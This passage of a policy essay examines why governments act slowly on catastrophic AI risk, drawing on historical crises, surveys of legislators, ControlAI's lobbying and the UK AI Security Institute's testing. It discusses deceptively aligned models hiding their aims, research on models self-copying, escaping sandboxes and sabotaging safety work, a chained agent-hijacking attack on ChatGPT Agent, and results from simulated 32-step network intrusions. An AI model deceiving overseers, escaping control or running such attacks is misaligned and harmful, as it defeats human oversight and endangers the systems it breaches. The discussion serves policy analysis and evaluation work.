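Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths. If the size of a disaster determined the strength of the rules that followed, Covid-19 should have produced the strongest rules of the four.

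The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency over Covid-19 in January 2020. Its members amended their health regulations in 2024, and on 20 May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO calls legally binding. But they postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) reported in November that countries cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex.

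The dispute is over how to share pathogen data and the vaccines developed from it. Laboratories and drug companies need samples and genetic sequences of a new pathogen quickly, and the countries where outbreaks begin want some assurance that they will receive the resulting vaccines. Hindustan Times reported in July 2026, in *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, that richer countries favour anonymous access to the sequences. Poorer countries object that nobody can collect a share of the benefits from an anonymous user. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival designs from African countries and the European Union, which differ on where the data should be stored and when the duty to share benefits should begin.

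The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that after the September round a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. A ninth round ended on 13 November without a finished text, though participants reported significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) listed three more rounds for January, February and March 2027, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. If they meet it, more than seven years will have passed since WHO declared the Covid-19 emergency, and countries will still have to ratify the agreement.

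In 2014, after US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, bird flu and smallpox, the Obama administration paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, although nobody had died. The government lifted the pause in 2017 and began to review such projects case by case. Many people suspect that the Covid-19 pandemic began in a laboratory, yet the next major revision of the rules did not come until May 2024. Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, the day before that revision was due to take effect. He also paused funding for dangerous experiments in the meantime and gave his science office 120 days to write the new policy, a deadline it missed.

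A few embarrassing accidents in government laboratories led to a pause within months, but after the pandemic it took four years to produce a new policy, and a second attempt followed a year later. One likely reason is that the government admitted its mistakes in 2014, whereas the origin of Covid-19 became a partisan question. Both policies worked mainly through federal funding, so officials had much less power over privately funded work. A similar rule would have little effect on frontier AI developers, who get most of their money from investors and customers.

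### Why the responses differed

Six features might explain the differences.

| | Thalidomide | Chernobyl | Ozone layer | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes | Yes | No, only forecasts | Yes, millions |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Incomplete at signing | Origin disputed |
| Remedy already drafted | Yes, a stalled bill | For notification, not for safety | Partly | Only the older health regulations |
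| Few producers | Yes | Fairly few | Yes | Few vaccine makers, many laboratories |
| Available substitutes | Yes, other sedatives | Not quickly | Expected within years | No |
| Rivalry between states | Little | Strong | Mostly commercial | Strong |
| Time to agreement | 11 months | 5 months for notification, 8 years for safety | 13 years from first warning, 2 from the ozone hole | 4 years for amended regulations, new treaty unfinished |

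Visible victims were neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to act. Rivalry between states did not prevent the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents, although these required very little of the rivals. Governments tended to respond fast when a remedy had already been drafted, but also when the remedy was cheap. The two conditions often occur together because governments rarely draft expensive remedies in advance.

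Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of those combinations. The cases are also unrepresentative. People remember them because the harm or the response was dramatic, and few people write histories of bills that stayed stalled because no scandal revived them. The law professor Jonathan Wiener, in *Book Reviews* (2005), made a similar criticism of Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, a study of societies that destroyed their own resources. Diamond had looked mainly at collapses, so he could not test which factors separated the societies that failed from those that coped.

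A few chosen cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The ozone treaty shows that governments sometimes accept real costs before a disaster, and Covid-19 shows that even a very large disaster does not always lead to strong rules. But these cases cannot be used to estimate how often either happens. That would require a set of dangers, including false alarms, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

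Subject to that caution, frontier AI resembles CFCs in one helpful way, because only a handful of companies make the most capable models. But DuPont could sell a replacement for the CFCs it gave up, whereas a developer that agrees not to train a more powerful model has nothing equivalent to sell. Climate change may be a closer parallel in this respect. Wilkinson and colleagues regard the response to it as a failure so far, with commitments that do not match the problem. They blame disputes over responsibility and the difficulty of winning support for expensive measures.

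### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener has a more general reason to expect neglect. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes how people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes so rare that nobody has lived through one. This differs from a "tragedy of the commons", in which many people each take too much from a shared resource, such as a fishery, until they ruin it. Societies often solve that problem because they can watch the fish become scarce and learn from their mistakes.

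He identifies three sources of neglect. The "unavailability heuristic" makes a danger with no examples seem unreal, because people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. "Mass numbing" means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths, and may even shrink. "Underdeterrence" arises because the threat of a lawsuit restrains a company only if courts would still exist afterwards and the company could pay, and neither is likely after a global catastrophe.

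In slides for the OECD, Wiener observed that an unusual event or crisis often spurs risk policy because the public reacts to it. With the rarest dangers, the usual pattern reverses and experts worry more than the public does, so politicians don't face the usual pressure to act. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, add that preparing for such dangers costs money now, while the benefits go to everyone in the world and to future generations. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the work to others.

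The ozone case looks like a counterexample, because governments acted even though nobody had lived through the loss of the ozone layer. Wiener could fairly answer that it was a commons problem, and his 2005 review lists the Montreal Protocol among the successes of ordinary collective action. CFCs built up gradually, satellites and ground stations could measure the damage, and people already knew what skin cancer was. The hole was a sort of warning shot, meaning an incident that reveals a danger without causing the catastrophe.

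That reply saves his theory but narrows it to dangers that give measurable signs early enough, even if they have never killed anyone. Barnett expects AI to give such signs. Deception is the reason for doubt, because nobody can measure a model's hidden aims from the outside the way a balloon measures ozone.

Wiener does not conclude that governments should respond to every imaginable catastrophe. His 2005 review discusses the judge Richard Posner's attempt to put a price on human extinction. Posner assumed 12 billion lives, present and future, at a deliberately low $50,000 each, for a total of $600 trillion. That figure would justify spending up to $600 million a year to remove a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction. But the same reasoning would justify spending on a very long list of dangers, because people can imagine more catastrophes as they consider smaller probabilities. Precautions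 can also create new dangers. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced many CFCs spared the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

Even so, Wiener thinks there is a good case for acting early on the rarest catastrophes, because governments cannot learn from experience with them. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, since a government can wait and learn when mistakes are survivable.

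### Preparing for an AI crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about foresight. They think binding international rules on frontier AI are close to impossible at present, because the United States and China are competing, other countries want access to the technology, and governments know much less about the models than the companies do. A crisis could break this deadlock by making it too damaging for governments to do nothing. But the opportunity would be brief, and governments would have to use whatever was ready.

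They therefore want governments to draft treaties now, with "red lines" agreed in advance, in modules that negotiators can adapt to whatever crisis occurs. They also want bodies such as AISI to have formal emergency powers that take effect automatically under set conditions. Banking rules adopted after the financial crisis of 2007–08 include a similar trigger. A bank whose score for global importance passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

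The evidence from Wilkinson and colleagues supports preparation, though perhaps not as strongly as they suggest. They chose their three main cases to show different kinds of response, so the cases are not a representative sample, and neither are the four above. One of them, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, also shows that a remedy can exist and go unused. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. The attack infected more than 200,000 computers within a day. Covid-19 shows that an institution can exist and still lack power, as WHO did. Wilkinson and colleagues accept both points and say that crises have not reliably produced good rules.

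A more serious objection is that some AI catastrophes would leave no time to learn. Waiting for a crisis before acting works only if the first crisis is survivable, resembles the worse one to come and happens long enough before it. Wiener describes the worst cases as sudden events that leave little or no chance to respond. Loss of control could be like that, because the first clear evidence of a deceptively aligned model's aims might be the catastrophe itself, and treaties prepared in advance would be no use by then.

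A defender of the report could answer that less capable systems will probably fail clumsily first, and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is some evidence for that. Those early failures would help only if they left governments enough time to act before a catastrophe. The fastest agreement among the four cases took five months, and in it governments promised only to report accidents. If Amodei's forecast about swarms of agents is right, a response that took as long as the nuclear safety rules or the Pandemic Agreement would come years too late.

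The report's best example suggests that governments can act without waiting for a crisis. American negotiators had a full draft of an amendment to phase down HFCs years before other governments were ready to agree. When the politics changed, the draft allowed governments to move relatively quickly, and in 2016 they adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol without a disaster forcing them to.

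## What lawmakers and officials know and believe about AI risk

Whether a government acts before a disaster depends partly on what its lawmakers and officials already believe. MIRI could offer only its impressions of officials in Washington, but other researchers have surveyed politicians directly. Most of the politicians surveyed want the government to regulate AI, but the researchers asked mainly about ordinary harms, such as surveillance and bias, and hardly at all about catastrophe.

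### Surveys of politicians and their staff

The best survey covers American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls elected officials, drew both samples at random from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two waves, so officials' views can be compared before and after its release.

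Both groups answered the same questions about whether the government should regulate AI, which federal policies would benefit the country, and what effects AI would have between 2025 and 2050. The share who wanted regulation rose from 56% to 74%. With samples this size, chance might account for about six points of that difference, but not eighteen. Support rose more among Republicans (43% to 68%) than among Democrats (75% to 84%), although the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

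Hatz and colleagues found no significant shift in local officials' support for any specific policy, or in what they expected AI to do to jobs, democracy or data security. The only other change was that officials as a group seem to have become much more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. The share who were optimistic fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share who were pessimistic rose from 35% to 55%.

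This supports Barnett, who expected impressive models to create demand for regulation before anyone had died. But the second wave began about two months after the open letter that called for a pause in training, so some officials may have been reacting to the warnings rather than to the models.

The survey is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The questionnaire listed seventeen specific effects of AI, but neither loss of control nor extinction was among them. The closest was war between great powers, which 56% expected AI to make more likely. Local officials also do not regulate frontier developers. Most of them (57%) thought their own government was unlikely to make any decision about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to make one.

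State legislators do write AI laws. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed them for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, published in January 2026, but the answers date from late 2021 and early 2022. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and heard from 129 offices, under 2%. Support fell as the proposals became more specific. Of those who replied, 96% supported "the careful management of AI", 65% preferred to start regulating immediately, and 45% would back a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. The parties also differed on method, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans wanting formal government regulation.

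Jacobson and colleagues saw the same thing happen to actual bills. In 2019 Idaho's legislature debated the software that courts use to judge whether to release a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Some opponents denied that there was any bias, and others doubted that anyone could supply the proof. The sponsor replaced the requirement with a transparency rule, and legislators unanimously passed the new version, which opened the software's documents to the public. A bill requiring frontier developers to prove their models safe could easily be weakened in the same way.

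The pollster YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs in May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The government was still relying on those regulators in December 2025, when a minister told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

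There appears to be no good survey of national legislators or their staff from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is a series of polls of congressional aides by CNCT Capitol Pulse. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reported that 86% wanted the government to regulate AI, but gave no date, sample size or question wording. The choice seems to have been between government and private industry, because those two answers add up to 100% within each party. An aide who wanted hardly any regulation could therefore have picked the government. The 86% also can't be a true average, because it is lower than the figures HillFaith gives for both aides over 30 (88%) and younger ones (94%). It is the midpoint between the two parties' figures, not weighted by the number of aides in each.

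The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports a later Capitol Pulse poll in which 57% of aides favoured a mix of federal and state rules. This result helps predict fights over who should regulate AI, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the aides think AI is. Aides who want a law also don't necessarily expect one. In an older poll of Capitol Hill, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*, only 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year.

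What members of Congress say to each other may be more revealing than these polls. At a roundtable in April 2026, members of both parties described their fears about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) lists several. One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked whether it should be illegal to generate pornography of real people. A third worried that a model might decide on moral grounds to stop American forces from killing someone. This last fear is about losing control of an AI system, though the worry is that the model would be too scrupulous. Because their fears vary this much, politicians who all say they are worried about AI may want very different laws.

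### Why worried officials may do nothing

Interviews are better than polls at explaining why people who see a danger don't act on it. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, for 30 to 80 minutes each, from late 2019 through 2020. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. Nathan and Hyams started with people they trusted and asked for introductions, which got them some very senior interviewees but not a representative sample.

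The interviewees were pessimistic about their own fields. One who had written AI policy was not sure how governments would respond to a big international crisis involving AI. In late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, a senior government adviser on epidemics predicted that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only after something had happened, just as the United States had rethought its security after the attacks of September 2001.

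Their explanations were incentives and lack of time. On incentives, the epidemics adviser said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies, because budgets go to everyday needs and each emergency looks like an exception. On time, a former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who cannot think much beyond the next thing. Lack of time is easier to fix, because a minister who is merely too busy can set up a body such as AISI to do the thinking, while one who gains nothing by acting will probably ignore its advice.

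Nathan and Hyams also noticed that interviewees quickly turned from threats to achievable tasks. When they asked an official in British research policy about the dangers of future technology, the conversation soon moved to which lessons from Covid-19 could improve existing practice. This is a good habit in an administrator, but it is nearly the opposite of the security mindset because it draws attention to problems that have known solutions.

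Vocabulary was also an obstacle. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders, and that "tail end risk mitigation" was closer to the language they already used. Another hoped that within three to five years they could tell a four-star general they worked on existential risk without sounding like a "doomsday prepper".

One story in the interviews suggests that lawmakers' beliefs don't always predict laws. An interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention, then helped the aide change a few words in a directive, which led the government to spend a significant amount of money on research into the ethics of one such risk. According to the interviewee, the member didn't care about these issues or understand them. Small measures may therefore need only one convinced aide, but even general agreement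 may not be enough for large ones. Nathan and Hyams cite climate change, where senior officials have long accepted the science without acting decisively on it.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, the group behind the British parliamentarians' call for stricter rules, wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. It began approaching UK parliamentarians in late 2024 to explain the danger in person. By mid-May 2025 it had briefed more than 70, roughly a third each from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One of the policy advisers who gave the briefings estimated that 80% to 85% of these politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had done little more than occasionally ask a chatbot for help with something like a speech. One in three of those briefed agreed to sign a statement about the risk of extinction.

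A year later, the pseudonymous writer lgonza and a co-author reported that the statement had grown to 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and that ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when their meeting began went on to sign.

If each of 160 meetings was with one politician who had not yet signed, a 48.5% signing rate would have produced about 78 signatures. Around 47 of the 125 signatories would then have signed some other way, for instance by replying to an email. People who sign without hearing the argument either had already made up their minds or thought that signing committed them to very little.

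The success rate also seems to have improved. If a third of the first 70 signed, and nearly half of all 160 did, then about 60% of the later 90 did. The true figure could be lower, because some people from the early meetings may have signed months afterwards.

Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are surely more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, so these results don't show that half of Parliament would sign after a briefing. But if ControlAI had been working through a small supply of sympathisers, its success rate should have fallen, especially since the adviser started with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI. The adviser then found that cold approaches worked better than expected. The pitch may have improved, or the news may have helped persuade politicians. Early signatures may also have made it safer for others to sign.

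The statement opens with the fact that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. A politician could accept that they said this while doubting their warning. The signatories also make a strong claim of their own, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They then ask for binding regulation of the most powerful models, which the government had already promised. Nothing in the statement concerns models that behave well only in tests, so it is no evidence that signatories have thought about the hard part of the problem.

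Signing also commits nobody to a vote or a budget, and most signatories have no power over either. The 93 signatories at Westminster are split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed. Some signatories have since supported a bill and an amendment that ControlAI helped to draft. In December 2025 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, still thought that most lawmakers had not heard of superintelligence and its dangers, according to California Insider.

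lgonza and the co-author are much more impressed. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed. They are open about their conflict of interest. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. They also chose the eight campaigns themselves. Still, they published enough detail for others to check the comparison. The last column below divides their totals by time and by their estimates of how many staff worked on Parliament.

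| Campaign | Signatories | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Signatories per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | About 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |

ControlAI collected names about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but apparently no faster per person employed on the task. The People's Pledge won the support of nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI, in less time. But both of the other campaigns had large advantages. Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public wanted a referendum on the EU before the People's Pledge began. Very few politicians anywhere had endorsed a warning about extinction from AI before ControlAI asked them to. ControlAI's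 campaign seems to have gone unusually well for such a strange-sounding cause.

The evidence lgonza and the co-author give doesn't establish their conclusion that more money for ControlAI would be "among the most cost-effective interventions" against extinction. That depends on whether signatures lead to laws, and their own examples are mixed. Friends of the Earth collected the signatures of 412 MPs for a climate bill in the 2000s, and Parliament passed a climate act about three and a half years after the campaign began. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a group of MPs that peaked at more than 130, then fell to 49 in the 2024 election.

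Results from North America are harder to judge. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held a series of hearings on superintelligence, for which ControlAI claims credit in its *2025 Impact report*. Hearings are better evidence than signatures because they take up committee time and put witnesses on the record. In the United States, ControlAI advertises more than 100 briefings since mid-2025, but that figure combines members of Congress with their staff. lgonza and the co-author count 18 members and, separately, staff at more than 90 congressional offices. The 18 members are about 3% of Congress, and neither count shows how many people changed their minds.

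### Who else politicians hear from

AI companies were meeting ministers while ControlAI was briefing parliamentarians. In official disclosures for the fifteen months to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and other supporters of the technology, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry.

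The analysis warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison. It compares meetings with ministers, whom companies prefer to see, with briefings of backbenchers, whom ControlAI prefers to see. The true number of industry contacts is probably higher, because MPs do not have to disclose their meetings and companies also lobby informally. But ministers meet companies as part of their job. Some of these meetings were presumably about investment or data centres, and an executive who sees a minister may well ask for safety rules, as some have done in public. The count is decent evidence of who has access to the people who can put a government bill before Parliament, but poor evidence of what those people were asked to do.

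One reader of the adviser's account of the briefings argued that if a group as small as ControlAI can move politicians this easily, lobbyists with more to offer can presumably move them further. Another reader answered that this would hold only if parliamentarians followed the first person they met. The adviser's experience is some evidence that they don't. Several of the people ControlAI briefed, especially MPs and their staff, said that technology firms often came to them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. If so, some of those who signed had probably heard from the firms first.

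### What gets in the way

The adviser blamed ignorance mainly on small offices. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly any office can spare someone to study AI. This fits what Nathan and Hyams heard about lack of time, and helps explain why a 45-minute briefing could make such a difference.

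A second obstacle was the politicians' experience with the technology. One aide told the adviser that ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and not very good at those. Most people who try a chatbot on small tasks see nothing to suggest that its successors might be dangerous. From the industry's side, Amodei similarly recalls that AI once looked to outsiders like a new consumer app or a cryptocurrency, which made it hard to convince most policymakers to do anything about it.

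Familiarity with AI has since increased, at least in Washington. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that members of Congress and their aides were using AI to write speeches, sort mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. An aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had pasted a chatbot's answer, time stamp included, into the public record of a defence bill. Luna was unembarrassed and said most staff used AI.

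But using AI more does not necessarily make people more concerned about it. In June the director of the Congressional Research Service, which summarises bills for members, told a House panel that less than 3% of its AI-written summaries had met its standards (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*, 2026). People who have mainly seen AI do clerical work hastily and unreliably may find it harder to imagine an AI agent breaking into a company's network.

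Other politicians assumed that somebody else would deal with the problem. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably risky, because that is the board's job. MIRI described the same misplaced trust in Washington. When the adviser asked whether boards always prevent harm, most people saw at once that they don't. This kind of trust seems shallow, so better information might change it.

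Defeatism was harder to counter. Some politicians pointed out that governments had failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet, and asked how they could manage something as powerful as advanced AI. The adviser answered that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act beforehand. This explains why governments should act early, but it doesn't address the doubt about their competence. A politician who has watched regulators struggle with social media for years has some reason to think they would struggle with AI too, however early they started.

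The obstacle most relevant to deception was a misunderstanding of how AI works. Some politicians wrongly believed that engineers must have programmed whatever a system does, and others that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. Developers neither choose nor fully understand what training produces inside a model, and a model could deceive people simply because deception works. Someone who thinks that engineers write every behaviour will naturally assume they can find and delete a bad one, and may see no need for a law about hidden aims.

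### Talking about the end of the world

ControlAI's adviser found it was a mistake to open by telling politicians that AI might cause extinction, because they would ask how, and the adviser lacked the standing to answer convincingly. It worked better to hand them the 2023 statement and let them read the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed it. Politicians do listen to experts, as Barnett expected, though they may need to see the experts' signatures first.

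Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that people who warn of extinction do not fully realise how they sound to policymakers. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) describes much AI policy work as "eschatological", or concerned with the end of the world. He imagines a senior policymaker who spends the morning thinking about a land war in Europe, inflation and a collision between the United States and China, and then gets a classified briefing on seventeen groups that are planning attacks. Next, an earnest young person with a PhD explains that something like a god will arrive in two years, and that everyone will die unless the government makes it a priority. The visitor compares the situation to Russian roulette with a gun whose chambers and bullets nobody can count. The companies building the technology are largely outside the government's control.

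Clark then supposes that the policymaker does everything the visitor asks. The policymaker's reward is having prevented or delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and most of the rest did not expect. Nobody can easily tell whether the measures were any good. When the policymaker asks, the visitor says that they were the minimum, that they gained some time, and that the danger has meanwhile grown.

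The scene is invented, and Clark's own company is among those creating the danger he describes. But it agrees with what Nathan and Hyams heard about busy lawmakers and alarming vocabulary. ControlAI's results suggest that the strangeness of the message may be a smaller problem than lawmakers' lack of time. A third of the lawmakers it briefed signed its statement, although people had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

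The lack of any reward looks harder to overcome. Frances Kelsey became famous for keeping thalidomide out of the United States because the harm in countries that sold it showed what she had prevented. A minister who prevented a global AI catastrophe would have no such comparison. Voters would see only the burden of the rules, and critics could say that nothing would have happened anyway.

Opinions can still change very quickly, and they can also change back. A reader of Clark's essay observed that in 2020 shutting down society and staying at home went from sounding crazy to being normal within about two weeks. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, contrasts the 2023 Bletchley summit with its successor in Paris in early 2025. The organisers of the Paris summit had dropped "safety"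 from the title, and the US vice president, JD Vance, announced that he was not there to talk about it. Governments had not become less informed in between. Whittlestone thinks it reasonable to assume that some officials would care more if they knew more, but she warns that this assumption has limits because priorities and governments also change.

Whittlestone therefore recommends measures that politicians would want for other reasons. Preparing for an AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid, for example, makes sense even to someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd. Such measures should be easier to pass, but they address misuse better than loss of control, because a minister who wants protection from hackers has no particular reason to ask whether a model is hiding something. Her other main example is AISI's testing, which a government can value for national security or economic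 growth without believing that an AI system could escape human control.

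## The UK AI Security Institute and the testing of AI models as security threats

AISI's staff spend much of their time trying to get frontier models to do dangerous things, often before public release, and reporting the results to ministers. AISI should therefore be more likely than any other part of a government to have the security mindset.

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". DSIT wanted the government to test models itself for two main reasons. Most testing took place inside the companies, where outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, because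 judging how much a model would help a weapons programme requires knowing which steps in such a programme are difficult.

DSIT also said the institute would not regulate anyone, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or declare any system safe. It was sensible not to declare systems safe, because passing a test can prove little. The decision not to regulate was a larger concession, because it left the institute with no way to make a company do anything.

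By May 2024 the technical team had more than 30 researchers, according to AISI. The Associated Press reported that $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which would put the budget at roughly $80 million a year. That is large for a testing body, but much less than developers spend on the models it tests.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech at the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. The timing made the new name look like an attempt to please Washington.

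Kyle (2025) gave a different explanation in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wanted the name to reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department were handling. It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would test models wherever they came from.

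The 2023 plan had four headings: dangerous uses, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Only effects on society became a lower priority, and AISI has still continued to publish research on flattery and political persuasion. Kyle ended his letter by warning that risks might come from the models themselves and not just from people misusing them. AISI's later work suggests that he meant it. Its researchers have studied whether models can copy themselves, break out of the sealed environments they run in, or sabotage safety research.

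The change to "security" was probably neutral or slightly helpful for work on catastrophic risk, since it removed some competing priorities. Its drawback is that the word suggests an enemy, and people could lose control of AI without one being involved.

### The American institute and its relatives

The United States created its own AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department at almost the same time. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and late that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

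The Commerce Department has since changed the American institute's full name more than once. In June 2025, under Trump, it chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" as Britain had. It told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess models from rival countries. It also asked CAISI to protect American industry by guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

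CAISI can do good work on its $10 million. In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI to look for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's experts found two flaws that they at first thought would be useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could give an outsider control of the computer systems that the agent was using. But $10 million can't fund many teams like this, and several developers each release several models a year.

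The idea has spread beyond these two countries. AISI has partnerships with bodies in France, Canada, Australia and Germany, and an international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026. The network, which also began with "safety" in its name, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. These partnerships help institutes share methods and results, but don't give any institute the power to demand a model from a developer.

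### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's researchers began testing AI models' hacking ability in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to short puzzles in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data. A real attacker has to combine many such steps, so they built a simulation called The Last Ones.

The simulation is a small company network, running on AISI's own machines, with weaknesses that its designers planted. An AI agent starts with access to the network and a set of ordinary security tools. It has to explore the network, obtain other people's credentials, move from one machine to another and copy sensitive data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. An attempt succeeds completely only if the agent copies the data, but the testers also record how far it gets. They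 stop each attempt after 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

No model had completed the attack before April 2026, when AISI reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The table gives that result and later ones, including results from two other simulations.

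| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulation | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
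| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three successes to six could also be luck, because two equally good models with a success rate near 45% would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The step counts are better evidence. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial equipment, which no model had managed before.

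By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found them about seven months behind on this simulation. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open-weight models limit what any government can achieve by restraining the leading companies, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

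The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a careful company, because nobody defends the network and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

### How quickly the tests wear out

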